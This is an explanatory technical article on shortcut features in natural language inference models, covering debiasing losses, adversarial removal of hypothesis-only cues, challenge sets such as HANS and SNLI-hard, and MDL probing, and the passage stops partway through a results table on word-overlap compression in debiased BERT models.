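# Whether debiasing removes shortcut features from language model representations or only hides them

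## Shortcut features, debiasing methods and probes

A shortcut feature, or cue, is a property of the input that predicts the label in a model's training data but is not what the task is about. Language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text) pick up such cues when researchers fine-tune them on labelled examples, and then make errors on inputs where the cue points to the wrong label. Debiasing means changing the training data, the loss or the model so that predictions depend less on a shortcut. Several debiasing methods do this quite well, but a model can stop acting on a cue while its internal vectors still encode it. Retraining part of the model later might then make its predictions depend on the cue again.

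Shortcut features were a problem before today's language models. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) lists cases going back to 2014, when Lai and Hockenmaier found that negation and word overlap predicted many labels in the SICK dataset. Image classifiers also use shortcuts. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) mentions one that labelled a monkey holding a guitar as a human, because guitars in its training pictures appeared with people and not with monkeys. By the end of 2019, researchers had several general debiasing losses for text, which they still use.

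### Natural language inference and its cues

Many experiments on this question use natural language inference (NLI). The model gets a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it might be true. The two standard datasets are SNLI, from Stanford, with about 570,000 pairs, and MultiNLI (MNLI), with about 430,000 pairs from a wider range of genres. For both, crowd workers saw a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one per label. Workers who want to finish quickly fall into habits, which are probably the source of the shortcut cues in these datasets.

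Negation is the best-known case. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. To contradict it, the worker wrote that the woman "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Adding "not" is about the easiest way to contradict a sentence, so words like "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. Entailments with a negation word are rare, making up only 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs in the MultiNLI training split used in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020).

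The neutral hypothesis for the same premise contains a hypothesis-only cue. It adds that the woman is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family", a motive the premise doesn't establish. Purpose clauses like this one are a sign of the neutral label, and both a reader and a classifier can spot them without seeing the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple text classifier that uses single words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, against 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, the figures were 53.9% and 35.4%. Negation is also a hypothesis-only cue, but researchers often test it separately because a short word list is enough to detect it.

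Detecting word overlap requires both sentences. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the hypothesis does not follow. A model that treats overlap as proof of entailment gets this example wrong, but the same rule is usually right in the MultiNLI training data, where 2,158 pairs support it and 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261 pairs, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" followed by "I care"), so a model could keep the overlap rule and handle these pairs by adding a rule about negation.

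### Encoder and output layer

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, write the classifier as two functions, one applied after the other:

$$f(x) = F(R(x))$$

The encoder $R$ turns the sentence pair $x$ into a vector $z$, the representation. The output layer $F$, usually a single linear layer, computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the entries of $z$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In most of these experiments, the encoder is BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and $z$ is the vector BERT computes for a special token at the start of the input.

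Debiasing might change the encoder so that $z$ no longer carries the cue, or it might leave the cue in $z$ and set the output weights so that the cue doesn't affect the output. The model's predictions could be identical in both cases.

### Four debiasing losses

The four losses below all use a bias-only model, a weak model that predicts the label from the shortcut and is used to steer the main model away from that shortcut. For hypothesis-only cues, the bias-only model is a classifier given only the hypothesis. For word overlap, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, gave it hand-made features, such as whether every hypothesis word occurs in the premise and whether the hypothesis is one unbroken stretch of the premise. They trained the two models together, without letting the bias-only loss update any shared encoder.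 Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, trained the bias-only model first and then froze it. Both methods use only the main model at test time.

For training example $i$ with correct label $y_i$, let $p_i$ be the main model's probabilities over the labels and $b_i$ the bias-only model's. A high $b_{i,y_i}$ means the cue alone gives the right answer. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p_{i,y_i}$.

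**Example reweighting** multiplies each example's loss by one minus the bias-only model's probability for the correct label:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-b_{i,y_i})\,\log p_{i,y_i}$$

Reweighting gives little weight to examples that the cue already solves, so the model has to learn from the rest. If the bias-only model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct label, the example keeps a tenth of its weight. The method therefore needs examples that the cue doesn't help solve. Clark and colleagues built a synthetic version of MultiNLI in which an added token nearly always ruled out one of the three labels. The bias-only model then gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal and reweighting did poorly.

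**Product of experts** multiplies the two models' probabilities and trains the main model on the loss of the combination:

$$\hat p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p_i + \log b_i), \qquad L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \hat p_{i,y_i}$$

When the bias-only model already predicts the correct label, the main model can reduce the loss only slightly by learning to predict it too. Suppose the main model gives each of three labels a probability of 1/3. If the bias-only model gives the correct label 0.9, the combined loss is about 0.11, compared with 1.10 for the main model alone. If it gives the correct label 0.05, the combined loss is about 3.0, and most of the learning comes from examples like this. When the bias-only model also gives each label 1/3, the combined prediction equals the main model's, and training proceeds as usual.

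The justification for multiplying is an independence assumption. Split the input into the cue $x^b$ and everything else $x^{-b}$. If these are independent given the label $c$, Bayes' rule yields

$$p(c \mid x) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x^{-b})\,\frac{p(c \mid x^{b})}{p(c)}$$

The bias-only model gives $p(c \mid x^b)$, and $p(c)$ cancels when the labels are equally common. Fitting the product to the data therefore pushes the main model towards $p(c \mid x^{-b})$, the prediction made without the cue.

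Clark and colleagues also built a dataset where the assumption fails. They added a token at the start of the hypothesis that usually matched the label, and another at the end that showed whether the first token was informative or random. The bias-only model received only the first token. When that token was random, the main model gave the label it indicated an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it about 33%. The main model had learned to offset the bias-only model's predictions, so it was still using the cue, but as evidence against the indicated label. Product of experts is still in use, for example in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), which applies it to hypothesis-only cues in SNLI.

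**Debiased focal loss**, from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, adds an exponent to the reweighting formula:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-b_{i,y_i})^{\gamma}\,\log p_{i,y_i}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ controls how strongly training down-weights examples that can be solved from the cue. The formula reduces to cross-entropy at $\gamma = 0$ and to example reweighting at $\gamma = 1$. At $\gamma = 2$, the usual setting, an example keeps 1% of its weight if the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9.

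**Confidence regularization** keeps every example at full weight and changes the target instead. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, first train a teacher, a model identical in design to the main one, in the ordinary way. They then flatten the teacher's probabilities $t_i$ according to how well the bias-only model does, and train the main model to match the flattened version:

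$$s_{i,j} = \frac{t_{i,j}^{\,1-\beta_i}}{\sum_k t_{i,k}^{\,1-\beta_i}}, \quad \beta_i = b_{i,y_i}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_j s_{i,j}\log p_{i,j}$$

The main model still learns the right label on easy examples, but with less confidence. If the teacher's output is 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 and the bias weight $\beta$ is 0.9, the target becomes roughly 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. If $\beta = 0$, the target is the teacher's original output. Because every example stays in training, accuracy on ordinary test data does not fall. In these experiments, BERT scored 84.3% on MultiNLI's matched development set both with and without the method.

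### Challenge sets

Researchers use challenge sets to check whether a model's predictions still follow a shortcut. These sets contain test examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer or doesn't help.

HANS, a dataset by McCoy and colleagues, tests whether models predict entailment from word overlap. It covers three versions of this shortcut, in which a model assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words, any unbroken stretch of it, or any complete phrase in its parse tree. For example, a model using the second version would wrongly infer "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced", and one using the third would wrongly infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". Templates generate 10,000 examples for each version, half of them entailed. HANS has only two labels, so answers of neutral and contradiction both count as non-entailment.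 Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were close to perfect on the entailed examples and mostly below 10% accuracy on the others.

A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS, so the 61.1% that Utama and colleagues measured for ordinary BERT is only modestly above that baseline, and the 69.1% after confidence regularization is a real but partial improvement. The non-entailed half of HANS is more sensitive to the overlap shortcut, but its score can mislead when read alone, because a model that had learned the opposite rule and rejected every overlapping pair would score 100% on it.

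SNLI-hard tests whether models rely on cues in the hypothesis alone. Gururangan and colleagues built it from the SNLI test examples that their premise-blind fastText classifier got wrong. One NLI model of the time scored 84.7% on the whole test set, 92.4% on the easy part and 69.4% on the hard part. Selecting examples this way does not rid the data of cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out, about filtering training data, that removing the contradictions that contain "no" would leave the word mostly marking neutral and entailed pairs.

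FEVER-Symmetric tests a related task, fact verification, in which a model judges whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that BERT reached 61.7% accuracy on FEVER from the claim alone, against a baseline of 33.3%. Phrases like "did not" indicated that a claim was refuted. To remove such cues from the test set, the researchers wrote a second claim and piece of evidence for each original pair. For example, one pair has the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and evidence that he is an English actor and director; the new pair changes "English" to "American" in both. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs gives two more pairs with the opposite label. Across the resulting 956 pairs, each phrase in a claim appears equally often with "supports" and "refutes", so a model that sees only the claim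 can do no better than chance. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs to 58.3% on the newly written ones.

This is the strictest of the three constructions because it balances all claim-side cues at once, including unknown ones, but it still tests only the model's predictions.

### Probes, and why their accuracy can mislead

A probe is a small classifier trained on representation vectors $z$ from a frozen encoder to predict some property of the input, such as whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. A linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Az + c)$, where $A$ and $c$ are learned. If it predicts the property well, the representation encodes that property in a form that a linear layer can use. This form is relevant because the model's own output layer is usually linear too.

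A probe's accuracy may reflect its own capacity to learn the task rather than what the representation encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this by comparing part-of-speech tagging with a control task. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the linear probe had a selectivity (the gap between real and control accuracy) of 26.0 points, compared with 4.5 for the other. The second probe's 97.3% is therefore very little evidence about the representation.

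Selectivity is still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, presents it as the baseline for judging a probe. It is harder to apply to NLI cues such as word overlap, which is a property of two sentences. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. Researchers can sometimes design a control for the case at hand. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels by position in a chain of reasoning, because its probes might have been relying on position.

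Accuracy is also poorly suited to comparing representations when both probes score above 90%, because the scores can differ only slightly even if the property is much easier to extract from one representation than from the other.

### Compression

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, evaluate probes by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels instead of by accuracy. In their setup, Alice has the representations and the property labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The easier the labels are to predict from the representations, the fewer bits she needs. If Bob has no information that helps predict the labels, she needs $n\log_2 K$ bits to send $n$ labels of $K$ kinds.

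The version that most follow-up work uses, online coding, goes like this. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, its random seed and its training procedure, and they cut the data into blocks of growing size. Alice sends the labels of the opening block at full price. Both now train the same probe on that block. Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block, where a label that the probe gives probability $q$ costs $-\log_2 q$ bits. Then both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on to the end. With block boundaries $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$ and $\theta_i$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total is

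$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

The total codelength reflects both how quickly a probe learns the property and how accurately it predicts it, because a probe that becomes accurate only after seeing most of the data has already added many bits to the total. Mendelson and Belinkov divide the codelength from uniform guessing by this total and call the result compression. Higher compression means that the property is more extractable.

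If Alice has to send 10,000 yes/no labels, half of each, and has no other information, she needs one bit per label, or 10,000 bits. Voita and Titov's boundaries fall at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on, roughly doubling each time. Alice therefore sends the first ten labels at one bit each, trains a probe on them, and uses it to send the next ten. She continues in this way until she sends the last 5,000 labels using a probe trained on the 5,000 before them. If the whole message takes 3,125 bits, compression is 10,000 / 3,125 = 3.2. That is about 0.31 bits per label, as if the probe had given the right answer a probability of around 0.81 throughout. Mendelson and Belinkov also measured a compression of 3.2 when they probed a fine-tuned baseline (BERT trained on MultiNLI without debiasing) for word overlap.

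Code length, measured in bits, can rank tasks correctly when accuracy ranks them wrongly. Voita and Titov probed the lowest layer of ELMo, an older language model, and got 93.7% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on random ones. Taken at face value, those accuracies would mean that the layer encodes noise better than grammar. The code was shorter for the real tags, at 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs on that layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly eight times and code length never did.

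Compression values depend on the probe, the number of examples and the number of labels, so they are comparable only when these match. For example, a compression of 3.2 on a balanced yes/no question cannot be compared with a value from 45-way tagging.

### Four meanings of "debiased"

A model that improves on a challenge set could be in any of four conditions, and papers use the same word for all four.

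The cue may be absent from the representation, so that no probe of a given type does better than guessing. This would be an odd goal for the cues above, because a model that could not tell whether a hypothesis contains "not" would be bad at detecting contradiction. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues make a similar objection to removing hypothesis features from the encoder.

The cue may be encoded but unused, meaning that a probe can detect it but changing it in the input does not change the prediction. High compression after debiasing fits this condition, and Mendelson and Belinkov report that compression tends to rise when debiasing works. A probe cannot show that the cue is unused because, as Belinkov stresses, it does not use the model's own output layer.

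A debiased model may not use a cue that is still recoverable from its representations. To test for this, researchers freeze the debiased encoder, replace its output layer with one trained on the original data with the ordinary loss, and run the challenge set again. If the score drops back towards that of the fine-tuned baseline, the old output layer was suppressing the shortcut, and the encoder still represented it in a form that a new output layer could readily use. If the score holds, the encoder has changed in some way that makes a new output layer less likely to rely on the cue, even though a probe may still find it there.

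Another shortcut may also have replaced the cue. Utama and colleagues raise this concern about losses that give less weight to examples a cue can solve, because the model then learns from a skewed remainder. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested debiased versions of BERT on challenge sets for cues that the debiasing had not targeted. Product of experts against word overlap raised the score on HANS from 63.8% to 71.0% but lowered the score on a test of hypothesis-only patterns from 73.9% to 70.1%. That test has only about 370 examples, so part of the drop may be noise. Reweighting against sentence length produced a larger drop, from 63.8% to 56.9% on HANS. HANS scores vary between training runs, and a lower score does not by itself prove that the model switched to word overlap, but a test for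 the length cue alone would have missed the drop.

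## Adversarial training against hypothesis-only cues

Adversarial training acts directly on a model's representation, whereas the four debiasing losses change what the model learns from each example. It adds a second classifier, the adversary, which learns to predict the unwanted property from the representation while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. If the adversary does no better than chance, the property seems to be gone. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups checked this by training a new classifier on the finished representations, and it usually did better than the adversary had. Most of the text experiments used LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word. BERT and its successors have since replaced them.

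### A fresh classifier recovers what the adversary missed

The main classifiers in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) predicted either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age group from the encoder's output vector. The race labels were estimated from dialect and location. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that random guessing would be 50% accurate on every task.

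With sentiment as the task and race as the attribute, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there, measuring 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, with the same architecture and on the same tweets. It scored 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Adversarial training still made race harder to predict, since an attacker scored 64.5% on an encoder trained without the adversary. When the task was detecting mentions, adversarial training lowered the attacker's accuracy from 71.5% to 63.1% for race, but only from 60.1% to 58.5% for gender and from 59.4% to 57.3% for age.

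Larger adversaries, higher adversarial weights and ensembles of adversaries all helped in some settings, but none reduced the attacker's accuracy to chance in every setting. Using five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy at recovering race from the sentiment encoder to 54.8%. With ten, the main classifier no longer learned its task.

The attackers behind the gender and age figures had probably learned quirks of one collection of tweets. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, tested attackers on tweets by other authors and on blogs, reviews and social media posts. Most scored within three points of 50%, even when the encoder had been trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues did not rerun the race experiments, where recovery was strongest, and they say that their results leave the main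 conclusion about adversarial training intact. But their finding means that a fresh classifier needs testing on new data before its accuracy counts as evidence of a general leak.

### Gradient reversal, step by step

The adversary and the encoder are trained toward opposite objectives. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) trained both in a single procedure, instead of two alternating ones, by putting a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. They wanted image classifiers that worked equally well on different kinds of pictures, such as synthetic and real ones.

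On the forward pass, this layer does nothing. The encoder computes a vector, the main classifier predicts the task label from it, and the adversary receives the same vector and predicts the unwanted property. Each prediction yields a loss. On the backward pass, the adversary updates its own weights $\theta_a$ in the usual direction, to predict better. The reversal layer then multiplies the adversary's gradient by $-\lambda$ before passing it on to the encoder's weights $\theta_e$. With learning rate $\mu$, the updates are

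$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a - \mu\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta_a}, \qquad \theta_e \leftarrow \theta_e - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta_e} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta_e}\right)$$

The minus sign before $\lambda$ makes the encoder change in whatever way most worsens the current adversary's performance, while the other term keeps the encoder useful for the task.

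### Two adversarial methods for SNLI

In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) used gradient reversal to train InferSent, a 2017 model, on SNLI. InferSent encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately. For each sentence, it looks up pretrained GloVe word vectors, runs an LSTM over them in both directions, and keeps the largest value in each dimension across the words. A classifier then receives both sentence vectors, their difference and their element-by-element product.

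In a companion paper, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, derive two methods from one idea. Instead of predicting the label $y$ from premise $P$ and hypothesis $H$, imagine predicting the premise from the hypothesis and the label. Spotting "nobody" in the hypothesis is no help with that. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(P \mid H, y) = \log p(y \mid P, H) - \log p(y \mid H) + \log p(P \mid H)$$

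Treating the last term as a constant leaves the ordinary training objective minus a penalty for labels predictable from the hypothesis alone. The two methods estimate this penalty differently.

One method trains an adversarial classifier to predict the entailment label from the hypothesis vector alone, and reverses the classifier's gradient before passing it to the hypothesis encoder. Researchers don't have to list the cues in advance, because the classifier can use anything in the hypothesis that predicts the label.

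The other method replaces the premise in some fraction of the training pairs with one from another random pair and keeps the original label. The model's normal classifier then predicts the label. Since the premise is now irrelevant, a correct prediction suggests that the hypothesis alone was enough to infer the label. On these pairs, training reverses the gradient into the hypothesis encoder and blocks it from the premise encoder. A reviewer pointed out that a neutral pair often stays neutral with a random premise, so the method penalises the model for a correct answer.

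On the SNLI test set, ordinary InferSent scored 84.22%, the adversarial classifier 83.56% and premise swapping 78.30%. Some loss is normal, since the cues help on SNLI. The drop on SNLI-hard is more worrying, because a model that had stopped using hypothesis cues ought to hold up relatively well there. Accuracy fell from 68.02% to 66.27% with the adversarial classifier and to 55.60% with premise swapping. Either SNLI-hard still contains usable cues or the encoder had lost information about the hypothesis in general. The adversarial classifier did better in transfer to other datasets, where it beat ordinary InferSent on 9 of 12 test sets, though by less than two points on eight of the nine, and with settings tuned separately for each dataset.

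### What a new classifier found in the frozen encoder

Belinkov and colleagues then froze the hypothesis encoder and trained a new classifier to predict the label from its vectors alone. Unlike an output layer retrained on full sentence pairs, this classifier receives no premise, so it can use only the cues in the hypothesis. If it succeeds, the cues are available in the vectors, but a model with access to both sentences may not rely on them.

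After adversarial training, the hypothesis-only cues could still be recovered from the model's representations. The adversary performed poorly, as intended, but a new classifier trained on those representations came close to the accuracy of an ordinary hypothesis-only model, which is about 69% on SNLI.

This result is harder to interpret because a classifier reached 63.26% accuracy even on top of an encoder with random, untrained weights, against 34.28% for always guessing the most common label. An ordinary hypothesis-only model beats that baseline by about 35 points, so about 29 of those points don't require a trained encoder. The cues probably come from the GloVe vectors. "Nobody" and "sleeping" each have their own vector, and a random LSTM scrambles these vectors without erasing the differences between them. Training never updated the word vectors, so the reversed gradient stopped at the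 LSTM, which kept receiving the same vectors for the cue words. The new classifier's success therefore shows that the LSTM failed to filter out the cues in the word vectors, but not that it had learned to encode them itself.

Belinkov and colleagues suggest applying adversarial training to the word vectors as well. That may not be enough, judging by an experiment in which Elazar and Goldberg swapped parts between an ordinary encoder and one trained against five adversaries. An attacker scored 67.8% when the recurrent network came from the ordinary encoder, but only 59.3% when the word vectors came from it.

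Premise swapping left less cue information hidden in the encoder than the adversarial classifier did. At stronger settings, the new classifier did worse, eventually falling below the random encoder, so the LSTM must have been discarding information that random weights would have let through. At one moderate setting, the model also predicted contradiction 43% to 88% less often for hypotheses containing each of ten giveaway words, such as "sleeping", "nobody" and "alone". The adversarial classifier had no consistent effect on predictions for these words. But the strong settings of premise swapping also reduced accuracy on SNLI the most, and it is hard to tell how much of the discarded information was cues and how much was meaning.

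### More adversaries and smaller vectors

In *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020) tested whether several adversaries could remove hypothesis-only bias from sentence representations when one could not. They trained InferSent on SNLI with sentence vectors of 256 to 2,048 dimensions, against 1, 5, 10 or 20 linear adversaries that each started from different random weights. They then froze the encoder, trained 20 new linear classifiers on the hypothesis vectors and reported the accuracy of the best one, which is a tougher test than training a single classifier. The table gives this accuracy in percent.

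| Adversaries in training | 256 dimensions | 512 dimensions | 1,024 dimensions | 2,048 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 65 | 66 | 66 |
| One | 44 | 52 | 58 | 62 |
| Five | 42 | 45 | 53 | 58 |
| Ten | 43 | 44 | 52 | 57 |
| Twenty | 44 | 44 | 52 | 53 |

With InferSent's usual 2,048-dimensional sentence representations, one adversary had almost no effect, in line with the earlier SNLI result, while twenty reduced the relearned accuracy to 53%. At 256 dimensions, one adversary was enough to produce nearly all of the reduction. Over ten runs per setting, five adversaries were significantly better than one at every size except 256.

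The size of a sentence vector may matter because a linear adversary can act on only a few directions at once. With three labels, its gradient can push the vector along at most two directions at any one step. A vector with 2,048 entries has many other directions in which the encoder can keep the same information. More adversaries cover more of these directions, but only if the adversaries differ. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) found that adversaries on a tweet classifier tended to learn similar things despite different random starts, so together they behaved like a single adversary. Adding a penalty that pushes the adversaries' internal vectors apart made the classifier's errors more even across groups.

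The low numbers in the table also depend on the new classifiers being linear. Stacey and colleagues trained against ten linear adversaries at 2,048 dimensions, then used a small nonlinear network to relearn the cues. The network reached 66%, the same as without adversarial training. At 512 dimensions with five adversaries, the linear classifier got 44% and the nonlinear one again got 66%. The representations still contained the cues, but in a form that linear classifiers recovered less well. Nonlinear adversaries reduced the nonlinear network's score only to 62% and 60%.

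Stacey and colleagues argue that hiding the cue from linear classifiers is enough for a model with a linear output layer, because such a layer cannot use what no linear classifier can find. The reasoning is sound, but even in their best setting a linear classifier reached 42% accuracy, about eight points above guessing, so it could still detect some of the cue.

The researchers also expected cleaner representations to generalise better, but the evidence is mixed. Across SNLI and 12 other test sets, training with 20 adversaries raised accuracy by an average of 2.5 points, compared with 1.6 for one adversary, but about four-fifths of the 2.5-point gain came from two of the datasets. On SNLI-hard, 20 adversaries added 1.7 points. Product of experts, which is not designed to clean the representation, added 4.2 points on SNLI-hard but lost 3.9 on SNLI itself. If hidden cues limited accuracy on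 SNLI-hard, the adversaries should have helped more there than product of experts did.

### Why beating one adversary does not imply removal

An adversary's failure puts no upper limit on the information left in the representation. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, show this with mutual information, the number of bits that the representation $z$ carries about a property $c$. It equals the uncertainty about $c$ beforehand, $H(c)$, minus the uncertainty that remains given $z$. The remaining uncertainty is the loss of the best possible predictor, and a real adversary can only match that loss or do worse:

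$$I(z;c) = H(c) - H(c \mid z) \;\ge\; H(c) - L_{\text{adv}}$$

For a balanced yes/no property, $H(c)$ is one bit, and an adversary that always predicts 50/50 also has a loss of one bit. The inequality then guarantees only that $z$ carries at least zero bits about the property, which is true of any representation. Ganin and Lempitsky had already noted that the adversary's loss measures what they wanted only if the adversary is optimal.

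In practice the adversary is not optimal, partly because it has to learn while its input keeps changing. Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2018), in *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes*, saw this in an image model that predicted whether towers of blocks would fall, where the cue was whether each block looked stable on its own. Once they froze the main network, the adversary's accuracy rose to that of a classifier on a network trained without an adversary. They concluded that the main network had kept the information but changed its encoding too often for the adversary to keep up.

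The encoder's changes during training are probably not the whole explanation. With one adversary at 2,048 dimensions, Stacey and colleagues also tracked an independent classifier that the encoder was not trained against. It reached 58% accuracy before they froze the encoder, compared with 62% for the best new classifier afterwards, so most of the cue was already readable during training.

Raising the adversarial weight too far can be counterproductive. The reversed gradient rewards the encoder for increasing the adversary's errors, not for removing the information it uses, and 43% accuracy on a yes/no question is as much evidence of that information as 57% accuracy. When Fuchs and colleagues raised the weight enough to push the adversary below chance, the main model's predictions began to follow the cue again. The network had to detect the cue to make the adversary wrong that reliably.

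Predictions can improve even when the information stays in the representation. At a moderate weight, the block-tower model's accuracy rose from 66% to 88% on towers where the cue was misleading. In Han and colleagues' tweet classifier, a single adversary only reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting race from the last hidden layer from 85.6% to 84.3%, but accuracy from the model's output scores fell from 70.1% to 61.5%. The information stayed in the hidden layer partly because most of the encoder was pretrained and fixed, like the word vectors in InferSent. Better predictions on unfamiliar data are still a reason to use adversarial training. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that estimate the age of mice from gene activity.

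The SNLI methods also depend on InferSent's design. InferSent encodes the premise and hypothesis separately, so it produces a hypothesis vector that an adversary or a new classifier can take as input. BERT normally processes the two sentences together and mixes information between them from the first layer on, so its representation of a pair has no separate hypothesis part to debias.

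## Probing debiased inference models for word overlap and negation

Mendelson and Belinkov trained BERT models using debiased focal loss, product of experts or confidence regularization, then probed each model's vector for the whole sentence pair to see how easily a cue could be extracted. The debiased models mostly did better on challenge sets than ordinary fine-tuned BERT, and in most comparisons the cue was also easier to extract from their vectors. They conclude that the more successfully a method debiases predictions, the more accessible it makes the cue. Their data support an increase in accessibility over ordinary BERT, most clearly on MultiNLI, but only weakly support the claim that more successful debiasing methods increase it more.

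### The probing tasks

Each probe answers a yes/no question about a sentence pair. The negation probe predicts whether the hypothesis (or the claim, in FEVER) contains any of 27 words, which include "no", "not", "nobody", "never", "empty" and every word ending in "n't". It does not account for double negatives or negation in the premise. The overlap probe predicts whether every word in the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, in any order. The subsequence probe predicts whether the hypothesis is one unbroken stretch of the premise. MultiNLI has too few examples of the parse-tree version of the shortcut to train a probe for it.

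Pairs with the cue are a minority in all three datasets, so Mendelson and Belinkov kept all of them and sampled an equal number of pairs without it. Guessing therefore gives 50% accuracy. The training sets range from 126,232 pairs for negation in MultiNLI to 4,438 for subsequence in SNLI. The MultiNLI subsequence test set has only 154 pairs, so each pair changes accuracy by 0.65 points. Compression is measured on the training pairs, so it is less coarse. Because some of the sets are small, the online code encodes the first 2% of the labels with a uniform code, compared with 0.1% in Voita and Titov's version.

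A probe could predict word overlap from the entailment label without detecting overlap itself, because most overlapping pairs in the training data are entailments and a fine-tuned encoder represents that label well. Probing only pairs that share a label prevents this. Mendelson and Belinkov did so after a reviewer suggested it, and they report the same trends but don't give the numbers.

### The models

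All the main models are BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, and each result is an average over five random seeds. The reference points are a BERT with random weights, a pretrained BERT without fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned baseline.

The debiased models differ in their loss, in their bias-only model, and in whether the main and bias-only models train together or one after the other. Some bias-only models receive the cue explicitly, as overlap features or as the hypothesis alone. Others learn shortcuts from the training data. One of these is TinyBERT, which has 4.4 million parameters and is too small to learn much beyond easy patterns. This follows *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), which uses a weak model without hand-built cue features as the bias-only model in product of experts. The other is a full-size BERT trained on a small sample, such as 2,000 examples from MultiNLI.

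Some combinations are missing from the results. Confidence regularization needs a fully trained teacher, so it does not suit joint training. The other two losses sometimes failed to converge when the bias-only model was trained on a small sample.

### Word overlap in MultiNLI

The table gives results for models trained on MultiNLI. The HANS columns show percent accuracy on the non-entailed examples for the matching version of the shortcut. A model that follows the shortcut gets all of these examples wrong.

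| Model | Bias-only model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | – | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Fine-tuned baseline | – | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Focal loss, joint | Overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
| Product of experts, joint | Overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
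| Confidence regularization | Small sample | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
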